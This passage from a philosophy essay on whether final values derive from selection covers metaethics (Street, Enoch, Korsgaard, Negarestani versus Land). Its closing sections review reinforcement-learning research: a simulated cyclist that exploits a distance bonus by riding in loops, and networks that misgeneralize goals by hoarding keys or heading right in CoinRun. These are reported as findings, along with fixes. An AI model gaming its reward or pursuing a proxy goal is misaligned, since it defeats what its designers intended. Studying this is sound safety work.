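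Street concludes that we should give up the independent truths. If what is valuable depends in the end on what we value, our values have nothing separate to match, so there is no coincidence to explain. This conclusion is much more modest than Land's, though the two may sound alike. Street starts from something like the selection version of the origin claim but doesn't infer that survival and resources are the only real purposes.

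Nagel agrees with Street that realism and the Darwinian account of moral judgement can't both be true, but draws the opposite conclusion. He rejects the Darwinian account because he is more certain that pain is really bad than he is of any evolutionary account of moral judgement. His position is consistent, but it requires giving up an account that has independent evidence in its favour, and he has only a sketch of what would replace it.

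### Enoch's harmony

Other realists question step 4. They suggest that selection and the truths about value might be related through some third thing, just as two clocks may always show the same time because one clockmaker set them both, although neither affects the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs match the truths, and offers an evolutionary explanation of this kind.

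Suppose that survival is usually good, at least for creatures like us. Selection tends to favour beliefs that help us survive, so it will tend to favour true beliefs about what is good, even though goodness never affects anybody's brain. For example, feeding children is good because it keeps them alive. Selection favoured parents who believed that it was good, because their children lived, so it is no accident that the belief is true. Enoch adds that he doesn't have to explain a perfect match between our beliefs and what is good, because people often get values wrong, and beliefs that were only roughly right at first could improve over centuries of argument.

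Critics usually object that Enoch assumes what he was supposed to prove. He relies on the premise that survival is good, which selection would make us believe whether or not it was true. Street compares realists to a woman who insists she has won a lottery, although her only reason for thinking so is that she bought a ticket.

A philosopher among the creatures who evolved like lions could give an argument of the same form as Enoch's. He would start from the premise that it is good for a male to spread his own line. Selection made males believe that killing a rival's young is good, and killing them does help a male to spread his line. He would conclude that his people's beliefs tend to be true, and not by chance. He and we would each think the other had started from a false premise.

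Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, think this complaint misses the real problem. Enoch does rely on beliefs his critics dispute, and on a moral sense he can't check without using it, but we can't check our senses or memory without relying on them either. If we could never use a belief until we had defended it against all doubters, we would have to give up almost everything we believe. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* reports a similar objection to Street from Katia Vavova, who argues that this kind of debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

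Korman and Locke think Enoch fails for another reason. Suppose you have been using a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives chance answers, to find out who has a crush on you. Once you realise that the beliefs it gave you have nothing to do with the facts about who likes you, you should drop them, even if you haven't worked out how likely they are to be wrong. Enoch admits that moral truths don't explain our moral beliefs, and that our beliefs don't explain the truths. According to Korman and Locke, this admission already undermines his belief that survival is good, so he can't use that belief to defend his other moral beliefs.

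Beliefs about the future don't seem to be a counterexample. I am entitled to expect tomorrow's sunrise even though it doesn't explain my belief, but past sunrises do explain it, and they are facts of the same sort. Enoch can't explain moral beliefs in a similar way, because he thinks no moral truth has ever had any effect. Korman and Locke's objection therefore looks stronger than the charge of begging the question. They conclude that realists need an account on which moral facts explain our moral beliefs, and they neither claim nor show that realism is false.

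Theists have such an account. If God knows that kindness is good and arranged history so that some creatures would come to love it, then its goodness helps explain why they love it. Enoch's account has no such designer. Pollack needed this argument against the secular realists, and it is a serious one. But theists still need other evidence that there is a God, and they must explain why he let selection give us hostility to outsiders along with kindness.

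### Why adopt a purpose from outside?

Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a difficulty even for those who are sure that God exists. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about purposes. If God wants us to be kind because kindness is worthwhile, then its worth doesn't come from God's wanting it, and the secular realists are right about where it comes from. If kindness is worthwhile only because God wants it, then cruelty would have been worthwhile if God had wanted that, and God had no good reason to prefer kindness to cruelty.

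Many theists reply that goodness depends on God's nature, not on what God decides to want. Aquinas thought creatures are good by imitating the divine goodness. Robert Adams develops a similar idea in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), where things other than God are good by resembling him. On this view, God couldn't have wanted us to be cruel, because he is loving by nature, and he doesn't consult any standard outside himself.

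This deals with the worry about cruelty, but someone can still ask whether God's nature is good because it is loving, or whether love is good because God has it. William Alston compared God to the metal bar in Paris that used to define the metre. Other things were a metre long by matching the bar, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was really a metre long. The comparison is not entirely comforting, because a slightly longer bar would have served just as well, and nobody wants to say that about a slightly crueller God. The theist can fairly reply that every explanation stops somewhere. Moore's stops at the truth that certain things are good, and Alston's stops at a being who is good. For someone who already believes in God, Alston's may be the better place to stop. But the main reason for trusting such a God is still that he is loving, which a secular realist also thinks is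 good.

Nagel makes a related objection in *The Absurd* (1971). If we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, we would know that our lives had a purpose in a larger scheme. But even if the creatures were brilliant and their meals important, that purpose wouldn't make our lives meaningful to us unless we also saw it as worth serving.

Nagel thinks we can question any larger purpose, including God's. If we can step back from our own lives and ask what the point is, we can do the same with a divine plan. If the plan needs no further justification, perhaps some smaller things don't either. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache doesn't need a cosmic reason to want the pain to stop. Pollack unintentionally supports Nagel when he tells a commenter that goals from evolution and purposes from above nature are equally "external" to us. If so, a purpose can't get its authority from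 being external.

The theist's best answer is that God doesn't create us for his own benefit, as a farmer raises animals for food. Aquinas saw no conflict in principle between the good of each creature and God's plan for the whole, and he thought that enjoying God is what would fulfil a human being. On this view, God is more like a mother who starts her son on the piano. At first he practises because she tells him to. By fifteen he hears for himself what is good about the music, and the purpose is no less his because she chose it.

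In that case, the boy's reason to play is what he hears in the music, not his mother's wish that he play, and an atheist can hear it too. The theist can accept this and say that the music is good because it resembles God, whether or not the boy knows it. People could then have worthwhile ends without believing in God, though God might still be what makes those ends worthwhile.

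## The view that purposes come from practical reason

The boy at the piano made his mother's purpose his own once he could hear for himself why it was worth having. Philosophers who follow Kant think something like this is true of every purpose. A desire, an instinct or a divine command gives a person something to consider, but it binds her only if she judges that it is a reason to act. On this view, our purposes come from *practical reason*, the reasoning by which people decide what to do, so we can't infer them from natural tendencies and don't need a realm beyond nature to supply them.

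Humeans think reasoning can't supply final ends, though they usually accept that we ought to take the means to the ends we have. Korsgaard argues that accepting this requirement commits them to more than they admit.

### What Ruth tells herself on a wet Tuesday

In a paper first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why anybody ought to take the means to an end. Suppose Ruth has decided to get fit. She knows that this takes exercise, and on a wet Tuesday evening she stays on the sofa. She seems to have gone wrong. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes roughly like this:

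1. A rule can guide Ruth only if she could break it.
2. If her end is just whatever she most wants when she acts, she can't break the rule about means. Staying on the sofa shows that she most wanted to rest, and a sofa is an excellent means to resting.
3. So having an end takes more than wanting it. Ruth must *will* it, which means committing herself to bringing it about.
4. A commitment has to hold against some contrary desires. If Ruth would drop fitness whenever she preferred to do something else, she was never committed to it.
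5. To keep to it on Tuesday, she needs something to say for fitness besides the fact that she wants it, because at that moment she wants the sofa more.
6. So anyone who is bound to take the means must already treat the end as worth pursuing.

If this is right, reasoning about means can't be the whole of practical reason. This is compatible with Gay's history of the money-lover, which is about causes, but it means that the young man already took warmth to be worth having when he was saving for coal. It also distinguishes Ruth from Omohundro's chess robot. We can predict that the robot will seek more computing power without supposing that it ought to, or that it would be at fault if it didn't.

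Korsgaard also rejects the realist's explanation, which is that "Ruth should take the means to her ends" is simply a truth about reasons. Learning this truth would give Ruth one more piece of information, but we would still need to know how that information could get her off the sofa.

A Humean can resist step 2 by suggesting that Ruth's end may be what she wants most over several months, so Tuesday was a lapse. This explains how she can fail, but not why the longer-lasting desire should have authority over the one she has now, which is the question Piper asked about the smoker. If Ruth answers that fitness matters more than an evening's rest, she has accepted step 6.

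Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, adds that if a woman had a duty to stay healthy, she would have a reason to exercise even if she didn't care about her health. Desire still seems to matter in ordinary cases, since Ruth could reasonably give up if the only effective exercise turned out to be horrible. Korsgaard answers that we choose a whole action, such as exercising in order to be fit, and Ruth may decide that this action isn't worth doing. Her desire led her to consider exercising, but only her decision could make it something she had to do.

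### The burglar's ladder

Korsgaard also draws a stronger conclusion, that nobody is required to take the means to an end unless some ends are themselves required. The six steps don't establish this. Ruth has to think fitness is worth pursuing, but she could be wrong, and she doesn't have to think everybody must pursue it.

A burglar who plans to climb through an upstairs window but forgets to bring a ladder is a harder case for Korsgaard's view. On that view, he had no reason to bring a ladder, because he had no reason to commit the burglary. Yet he has been foolish in a way that a burglar with a ladder has not. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to ends they don't really endorse, and so be clever or foolish in pursuing them. The burglar may even think he shouldn't break in. Wallace traces the fault to the burglar's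 beliefs. The burglar can't consistently expect to get in, believe he can't get in without a ladder, and know he isn't going to bring one.

This explains the burglar's stupidity without implying that his end is worthwhile, so it weakens step 5. It may not fully explain Ruth's case, though. She could make her beliefs consistent by admitting that she isn't going to get fit, and most of us would still think she had let herself down. Sylvan doubts that there is a separate kind of rationality concerned with means. On Sylvan's account, it is reasonable for Ruth to exercise because exercising expresses how she values her health.

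Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason*, accepts that instrumental reason's demand to take the means needs support from other demands of reason, and rejects them all, including the instrumental one. On the Humean picture he describes, Ruth was either mistaken about what would make her fit or less keen on fitness than she claimed. This view is consistent, but it implies that Ruth has nothing to reproach herself for, and few people who have broken a resolution feel that way. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* takes a middle position, on which the demand to take the means holds whether or not there are any moral demands.

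### Stepping back from a desire

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard explains how people judge their ends. On this account, other animals simply act on their desires, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Someone with an urge to send a furious letter can't settle whether to send it by pointing to the urge, because the urge is what she is asking about. If she thinks it over and still stands by the urge, which Korsgaard calls *reflective endorsement*, she has a reason to send the letter.

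Korsgaard tests the idea with the case of a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. Nobody would know if she destroyed it. The thought disgusts her, but she has read Hume, and she believes that people feel this disgust because unjust acts *usually* do harm. This one would do good, so her disgust seems to her misplaced, and she is tempted to do whatever is most useful. Korsgaard replies that the lawyer's attraction to usefulness is also an inclination, and that she can question whether it, too, gives her a reason to act.

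The questions have to end somewhere, and Korsgaard thinks they end in a principle that the person regards as her own. She thinks a person's principles depend on her *practical identity*, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. A doctor gets up at three in the morning for a patient because, if she refused, she would no longer be the doctor she takes herself to be. Most people have several such identities, as parents, friends, citizens or members of a religion.

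In a commentary printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who seems on this account to have an obligation to kill. Korsgaard accepted that the code binds him in a way, but argued that he has a deeper obligation to give it up. In her view, he needs reasons to act only because he is a human being who reflects. If he values the ends he has chosen, he must also value the humanity that enables him to choose them, both in himself and in his victims.

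Both of these steps are doubtful. In *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, Erkan reviews objections to the first from Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Langton. One difficulty is that whatever gives a thing its value needn't have that value itself, just as the officials who make somebody a chess grandmaster needn't be grandmasters. As for the second, the Mafioso might value only his own power of choice. Korsgaard says that a free person must follow some law, but that an egoist also follows one, which covers only his own interests. To get from there to morality, she argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. But the Mafioso can understand that his victim has a reason to live and still not care about that reason.

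This view may also not be a real alternative to naturalism and realism. If a reflective person is bound by what she endorses, we can ask whether this is a fact about psychology or an independent truth of the kind Enoch and Parfit believe in. *Metaethics and Its Discontents* (2012) argues that Korsgaard can't set such questions aside, since her theory can be better than its rivals only if it answers them better.

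### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's more recent answer is that the demands of reason are part of what it is to act. An action is something a person causes, so it has to be effective, which requires taking the means to her end. It also has to be *hers*, which requires acting on a principle she has chosen, not just on whatever desire she happens to have. Somebody who ignored both demands wouldn't be acting at all, even badly. Philosophers call this view *constitutivism*.

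Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", who resembles an agent but doesn't care about the standards of agency. If we tell him that he isn't acting unless he governs himself by principles, he can reply that he is content to do something very like acting. Similarly, a girl who moves chess pieces in whatever patterns she finds pretty isn't playing chess, but this gives her no reason to start. Enoch concludes that we would first need a reason to be agents, which an account of what agents are can't provide.

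Some constitutivists reply that the shmagent can't ask his question from outside agency, because he is asking what reason he has to be an agent, and weighing reasons is what agents do. This shows that he is already acting as an agent, but it may not give him a reason to be one. Similarly, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't leave the game, but he might still see no point in winning.

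*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* gives a better reply, which is that agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. For example, a woman may have had no particular reason to become a mother but now have excellent reasons to feed her child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, and that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

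So Enoch can't simply demand a prior reason to be an agent. But the mother's case is convincing because the child is hungry, not because feeding children is part of the definition of a mother. A constitutivist needs to find something in agency that matters in a similar way and that also gives grounds for condemning the Mafioso, who seems to be fully an agent because he plans carefully and lives by a principle.

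### Sellars on reasons and causes

What gives reasons their authority is different from what makes people act. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this distinction its best-known form in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when we say somebody knows something, we both describe her state and place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

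Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge is unsafe. A psychologist might explain her belief by three nights of poor sleep and a disaster film. The engineer would justify it by pointing to a crack in one of the piers. Both accounts could be true, but a council deciding whether to close the bridge should look at the pier. Actions can likewise be explained by their psychological causes or justified by reasons.

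A reason can also be a cause. Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a man might know his aunt was lonely and visit her only because he hoped to inherit her money. To say that he went *because* she was lonely, we have to suppose her loneliness made a difference to his going. So we should read Sellars's distinction as one between two questions we can ask about a belief or an act, not between two kinds of thing in the world.

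The distinction doesn't require anything beyond nature. Sellars thought that science is the final authority on what exists. But he also thought that a scientific description of people leaves out the standards they hold each other to, much as a physicist could describe every movement of a chess piece without mentioning that one of the moves was illegal. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, uses a parrot to show what such standards add. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as a child says it. Unlike the parrot, the child knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and can take back what she said if someone shows her that the light was misleading.

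Knowing what causes our choices doesn't remove the need for reasons either. Korsgaard imagines that a device in your brain will determine everything you think today. You decide to work, then realize the device made you decide that. You rebel and go shopping, then realize the device must have made you do that too. Trying to outguess it doesn't help you choose, so you have to think about whether the work needs doing, as you would if there were no device. The same is true if the cause is natural selection instead of a device.

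### Negarestani's inhuman

Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher whose early writing took up some of Land's themes, used this tradition against him. His essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014) relies on Brandom's idea that people who make a claim are committed to what follows from it, whether or not they have noticed. Suppose a woman says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them. She has never thought about pigs, but her reason commits her to a view about them too. If she realises this and comes to object to how a farm treats its pigs, she has a new concern. It isn't a means to the welfare of dogs, and she may never have met a pig, so habit doesn't explain it. If she now cares about pigs for their own sake, reasoning has helped to give her a new final value, in a way that the origin claim leaves out.

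Negarestani applies the same idea to being human. In the sense that interests him, people are human because they take part in giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who does this must accept that reasons may require her to revise her commitments, including her idea of what a human being is. He calls this demand "inhuman" because nobody can say in advance how much of our present self-image would survive it. The demand doesn't depend on biology. He holds that a machine that could bind itself by norms would be entitled to the same standing as a person, and that using it as a tool would be wrong.

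Land also writes about the inhuman, but means the opposite by it. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) contrasts the two meanings. In *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), Land wanted the human subject to dissolve into flows of matter and death. The essay argues that this fails because Land does not commit himself to any programme, and that it may even strengthen the despotic image of humanity he attacks.

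Negarestani's view is open to Street's objection that reflection only tests our values against one another. To guard against shared mistakes, Negarestani relies on criticism from other people, attempts to repeat results, and the real possibility of being shown wrong. These protect well against factual mistakes, such as false beliefs about bridges, but less well against mistakes about ends, since no experiment could show someone who is indifferent to pigs that pigs' pain matters.

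### Whether selection has the last word

In December 2025, Negarestani restated his position in the Triple Ampersand essay against Land. He charges that Land treats every objection as a symptom of something like fear or human vanity, and so never has to answer one. For Negarestani, a view is philosophical only if argument could force its holder to change it, so a position, however radical it sounds, is no longer philosophical if nothing could count against it.

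He thinks Land has replaced reasons with selection, so that whatever wins must be right. His first objection is that we often don't know what selection favoured. If every firm that survived a recession had cheap furniture, it doesn't follow that the furniture saved them. Even if we knew what saved them, we would have explained their survival without showing that it was good. He makes the same complaint about prices, which reflect scarcity and coercion as well as what people want. He also borrows a point from the Russian thinker Alexander Bogdanov, that people can change the conditions under which selection works. A new patent law, for instance, changes which drug companies survive.

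Land's position is stronger than this suggests. People who exchange reasons also need food, fuel and protection. Imagine a town that spends ten years debating whether to build a terrible weapon, while its neighbour builds one in two. The neighbour can end the debate, however good the town's arguments are. In the long run, the only reasoners left will be those who have survived selection, and they will reason by standards that have survived it too. Appealing to reasons won't exempt them from selection. Lê has defended Land along related lines. According to Negarestani, Lê thinks that the rationalists mistake human rules of discussion for the rules of thought itself, and that a superior intelligence might filter out our illusions better than debate does.

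The point about survival is true, and it should worry anyone who hopes that good arguments will prevail, but it is a claim about what will happen. The town's defeat shows that it was too slow, not that the weapon was worth building or that the neighbour's aims were good. Its citizens could also have treated the danger as a reason to decide faster. If Land is only making a prediction, a reader can accept it and still deplore the outcome, as a doctor can expect an epidemic and still fight it. But Land goes further when he calls resistance to the reversal of means and ends stupid. If he defends that judgement with arguments, he is giving reasons like anyone else. At a conference in 1996 he croaked invocations from behind the stage instead of reading a paper, which a critic can't refute but which gives no one a reason to agree with him.

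Negarestani thinks that "only time will tell", the Landian reply to rationalists, defeats itself, because those who give it are offering a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete. This argument is not quite enough, since an engineer may sensibly say that only a load test will tell whether a bridge is safe. But the engineer and her colleagues have agreed on what the test measures. The passage of time shows which things last, so it could show that a society had chosen bad means of surviving, but not whether the society was right about what to survive for.

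Ray Brassier, another philosopher who has engaged closely with Land, raised a separate problem in a 2010 talk on accelerationism. If the process that Land celebrates dissolves human agency, nobody will be left to act on the instruction to intensify it. Land could answer that the process doesn't need anyone's help, but then he would have no advice to give.

Negarestani is not always fair. He spends pages on the motives of Land's admirers and tells readers to treat it as a giveaway when Land's defenders say that things are more complex, which comes close to treating objections as signs of bad motives. He is more persuasive about what reasoning can achieve. He admits that cultures sometimes reach a point where thought can't control where they are going, and he compares thinking to designing a vehicle's steering gear rather than holding the wheel. He wants institutions in which people can challenge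 any claim to authority and repair mistakes, but he offers little evidence that such institutions would outlast rivals that act without discussion.

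## Whether selection and training turn useful means into final values

Negarestani can fairly say that an end isn't good just because it survives. But anyone who cares about ends other than survival will want to know which ones last, and this is partly a question of fact. If useful means become final values in nature, a process that selects agents by their results should lead them to value some of those means for their own sake. The exhaustion claim also requires the process to remove every other end, even if "real" only means "able to last".

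Computer scientists have studied how such tastes could arise in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each step. It is a rough stand-in for final value, because the program learns what leads to reward but has no further standard for judging the reward itself.

### Curiosity

The psychologist Clark Hull traced all motives back to a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. He explained the rest much as Gay explained the love of money, by arguing that something that regularly comes before food itself becomes rewarding.

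In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe why most psychologists came to think that this couldn't explain curiosity. In some conditions hungry rats would rather explore a new place than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to milk or warmth. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless food keeps following it, whereas exploring stays attractive even when no food follows.

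The last finding is also awkward for Gay and Mill, who thought a learned love of money could outlast its usefulness by decades. They could answer that a miser's money still brings him something, such as respect or a feeling of safety. But then the money still serves the ends he first wanted it for, which makes his love of it a less convincing example of a means becoming an end.

Exploring helps animals find food and escape routes. The baby seems to have valued it for its own sake from the start, because selection favored exploring for its usefulness. She didn't first value it as a means and later come to value it for itself.

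### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh and colleagues turn this idea into a search problem. They start with a learning program *A*, a set of environments in which it might live, and a measure of *fitness*, *F*, which gives a score to each whole life. Then they try out different rewards. For each reward *R*, the program lives many lives, learning from *R* as it goes, and they average its scores. The *optimal reward* is the one with the highest average:

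*R*\* = argmax over *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of one lifetime of *A* learning from *R*, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance within each of them. The program tries to maximise *R*, while the search evaluates *R* using *F*. The formula therefore distinguishes what an agent pursues from what its pursuits are useful for, which Land's argument treats as the same.

An obvious choice is to reward fitness directly. If fitness is the number of meals eaten, the program could get a reward for each meal and nothing else. The search includes this option, so the best reward must do at least as well. The question is whether also rewarding something else can do better.

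In the first experiment, the program moves around a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners each have a box. A closed box always contains food. When the program opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the open box then has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The search tried 54,000 rewards, which could depend on whether the program had just eaten and on the state of the boxes.

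| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward based on food alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, not opening a box | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards opening a box in itself, though less than eating. Over 200 sampled environments, programs with this reward function ate more on average than those rewarded only for food. Programs rewarded only for food tended to stay beside one box, waiting for it to close, while those with the best reward function ran back and forth between the two boxes, which in most of these environments is the better way to get food.

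A second version of the experiment gives clearer evidence about ends. Each life lasted 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. A program with the best reward still went back and forth between the boxes, opening them, so when food appeared it had already learned to open them. Its earlier box-opening can't have been a habit left over from feeding, or an outdated estimate of what the boxes contained, because it had never found food in a box. So if a program this simple can have ends at all, opening boxes was one of them.

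This supports the origin claim, provided that "instrumental" means useful for selection. Like the baby, the program didn't start out valuing boxes for the sake of food. The support is limited, though, because the search could only find rewards based on features that Singh and colleagues had chosen. They included the state of the boxes so that the search could find a reward for playing with them.

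The experiment also shows that a taste for a useful means can be too strong. Programs with some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more often than the program with the best reward did, but they didn't stop to eat. The search therefore favoured a taste for boxes that was strong enough to teach the program where they were but weak enough that it still stopped to eat.

### What a limited mind needs

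Rewarding food alone isn't the best way to get a program to eat, because the program is limited. It starts without information about where the boxes are, and its life is too short for it to learn the ideal routine from meals alone.

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a starker example. A simulated bird lives in three short corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, but it plans as though it could see everything that matters. If it is rewarded only for eating, it comes to expect food where it once found some and gets stuck. It eats about one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moves at random eats about 60. The best reward found by the search gives most of its weight to doing things the bird hasn't done recently and only a little to eating.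 A bird with this reward eats about 409 worms.

It still needs the small reward for eating. Otherwise it would mostly ignore a worm it was standing on and carry on exploring.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked how the benefit depends on the size of the limitation. This time the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst starting point, it needed to look eight steps ahead to find the worm. They compared the food-only reward with the best reward for each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the bird acted at random whatever its rewards were, so the choice of reward made no difference. At depth eight and above, the food-only reward worked perfectly. In between, a taste for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

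In another of these worlds, the bird's limitation was that it couldn't tell the two squares of a dark room apart. With the food-only reward, it kept going in and coming out on the same side, expecting that sooner or later it would come out on the other. The best reward made it dislike places where its predictions often failed, so it took the long way round and ate more than six times as much. This dislike was useful only because the bird was bad at predicting what would happen in the dark.

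Singh and colleagues report that the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels make a similar argument about people. If we fully understood how the world works, evolution would have favored wanting descendants and nothing else. Since we don't, it favored wanting food and sex.

These results support Land's origin claim by explaining why selection would make some useful means into ends, which the claim only asserts. But they also suggest that the better a mind plans, the less it needs this, which counts against Land's argument that intelligence has to value itself in order to become anything. The bird example suggests that a planner that can see far enough ahead doesn't need to love exploring, because it will explore whenever that leads to worms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general, and that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from having goals other than its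 designer's.

Land's defenders can reply that every real mind has limits. Even a machine far cleverer than any person will face problems it can't think all the way through, and it may handle those better if it has a standing taste for learning. This reply gives them good reason to expect that advanced minds will be curious for curiosity's sake, but not that they will be curious and nothing else. Other rewards are useful too; for example, a bird that got no reward for eating would hunt poorly.

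### A bonus that leads in circles

Designers of learning programs often want to reward useful steps without turning them into ends, because a program may otherwise repeat the steps just to collect the reward. This happened in the 1990s, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They gave it a bonus for getting closer, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

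In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to avoid this. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out their method. The designer gives each state *s* of the world a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the program moves from *s* to *s*′, it gets a bonus of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The bonus pays the program for moving to a more promising state but charges it for moving back.

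Suppose γ is 0.9, and the cyclist can be far from the target, with potential 0, or near it, with potential 10. Moving from far to near gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but because this happens a step later, it counts for 0.9 × −10 = −9. The rewards for a complete loop therefore add up to 9 − 9 = 0.

By contrast, if the cyclist gets a simple bonus of 9 for each approach and no penalty for retreating, it can collect the bonus every second step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the total is 9 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 47. If reaching the target is worth 20 and ends the ride, going straight there is worth only 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. A program that learns well will therefore ride in circles, and a better learner will start doing so sooner.

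With the careful bonus, the discounted bonuses along any endless route cancel out, except for a term that depends on where the program started. The program can't change its starting point, so the bonus can't affect which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that under standard conditions any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. Some other changes to the reward also leave the best policies unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of such changes.

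Many learning programs keep an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora proved that giving such a program the careful bonus has the same effect on its learning as giving it no bonus but raising its initial estimates by Φ. So the bonus is a hint, like telling the music lover that a ticket is worth about 90 before she has done the sum. Experience will correct the hint if it is wrong, and she never acquires an *r*, a value that the ticket has for her apart from the concert.

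A hint of this kind can speed up learning, but it wouldn't have helped the bird in the corridors, because that bird was already following the best plan given its mistaken picture of the world. To change its behavior, the reward had to change which plan was best. Singh and colleagues note that a temporary bonus would also have helped little in the world where the boxes stayed empty for half a lifetime, because its effect might have worn off before the food arrived.

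A bonus that only gives hints is safe, but it can't make up for an agent's lasting limitation. To do that, the bonus has to give the means some weight of its own, and the agent may then keep pursuing the means even where it doesn't serve the original goal. People's taste for sugar fits this description, since it persists where eating more sugar does them no good.

### Keys and chests

In these experiments the designer, or a search on the designer's behalf, put the means into the reward. The money-lover, by contrast, got his coal and his warm room only by spending money, yet he came to love the money anyway. A closer parallel would be an agent that is rewarded only for the end and comes to value the means on its own.

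*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports something like this in a neural network trained to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Each key opened one chest and was then used up. The network got a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

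The researchers then tested the network in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with four chests and eight keys, for example, it needed only four keys. It routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it started moving toward the keys it was already carrying, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

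This experiment is small and old by current standards, and newer systems may not make the same mistake, but it illustrates well how the mistake arises. During training, "collect every key" and "collect the keys you need" led to the same moves, so the network couldn't learn the difference from the rewards. Keys are also a more frequent sign of success than chests, which Langosco and colleagues suggest made them easier to learn about. Even in the test mazes, the penalty for collecting extra keys was slight. The network discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour would have reduced the value of the last chest by about 5%.

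Like a miser, the network collected things it couldn't use. It reached the extra keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed series of movements. But we don't know whether it had a final value for keys or an outdated estimate of their usefulness. A miser can learn that his coins no longer buy anything, whereas Langosco and colleagues had stopped training the network before the test, so it couldn't learn that the extra keys were useless. Even if further training in the new mazes had made it stop collecting them, that wouldn't have shown which it had, because training could remove a final value as easily as it could correct an estimate.

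Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the question may have no single answer for a network like this. During training in a game called CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how well things were going. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimating part gave its highest scores to places just before the wall, but the part that chose moves went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The estimating part seemed to favour the wall, the part that chose moves seemed to favour going right, and neither responded much to the coin.

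Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare cases matter so much. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and in 99 mazes out of 100 the cheese is in the top left corner. If finding cheese is worth 1, a mouse that always looks for cheese averages 1, and a mouse that just goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it could produce either mouse. The paper proves a general version of this, which shows that the wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is.

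They propose replacing randomly chosen mazes with ones picked by an opponent, which looks for the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best score it could have achieved. Training then tries to make this worst shortfall as small as possible. The opponent will soon find mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the corner-seeking mouse scores 0 instead of 1. If training reduces the worst shortfall to 0.01, the mouse will score within 0.01 of the best possible on *any* mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The proof assumes that designers can create mazes that expose the wrong goal and can reward the right behaviour in them.

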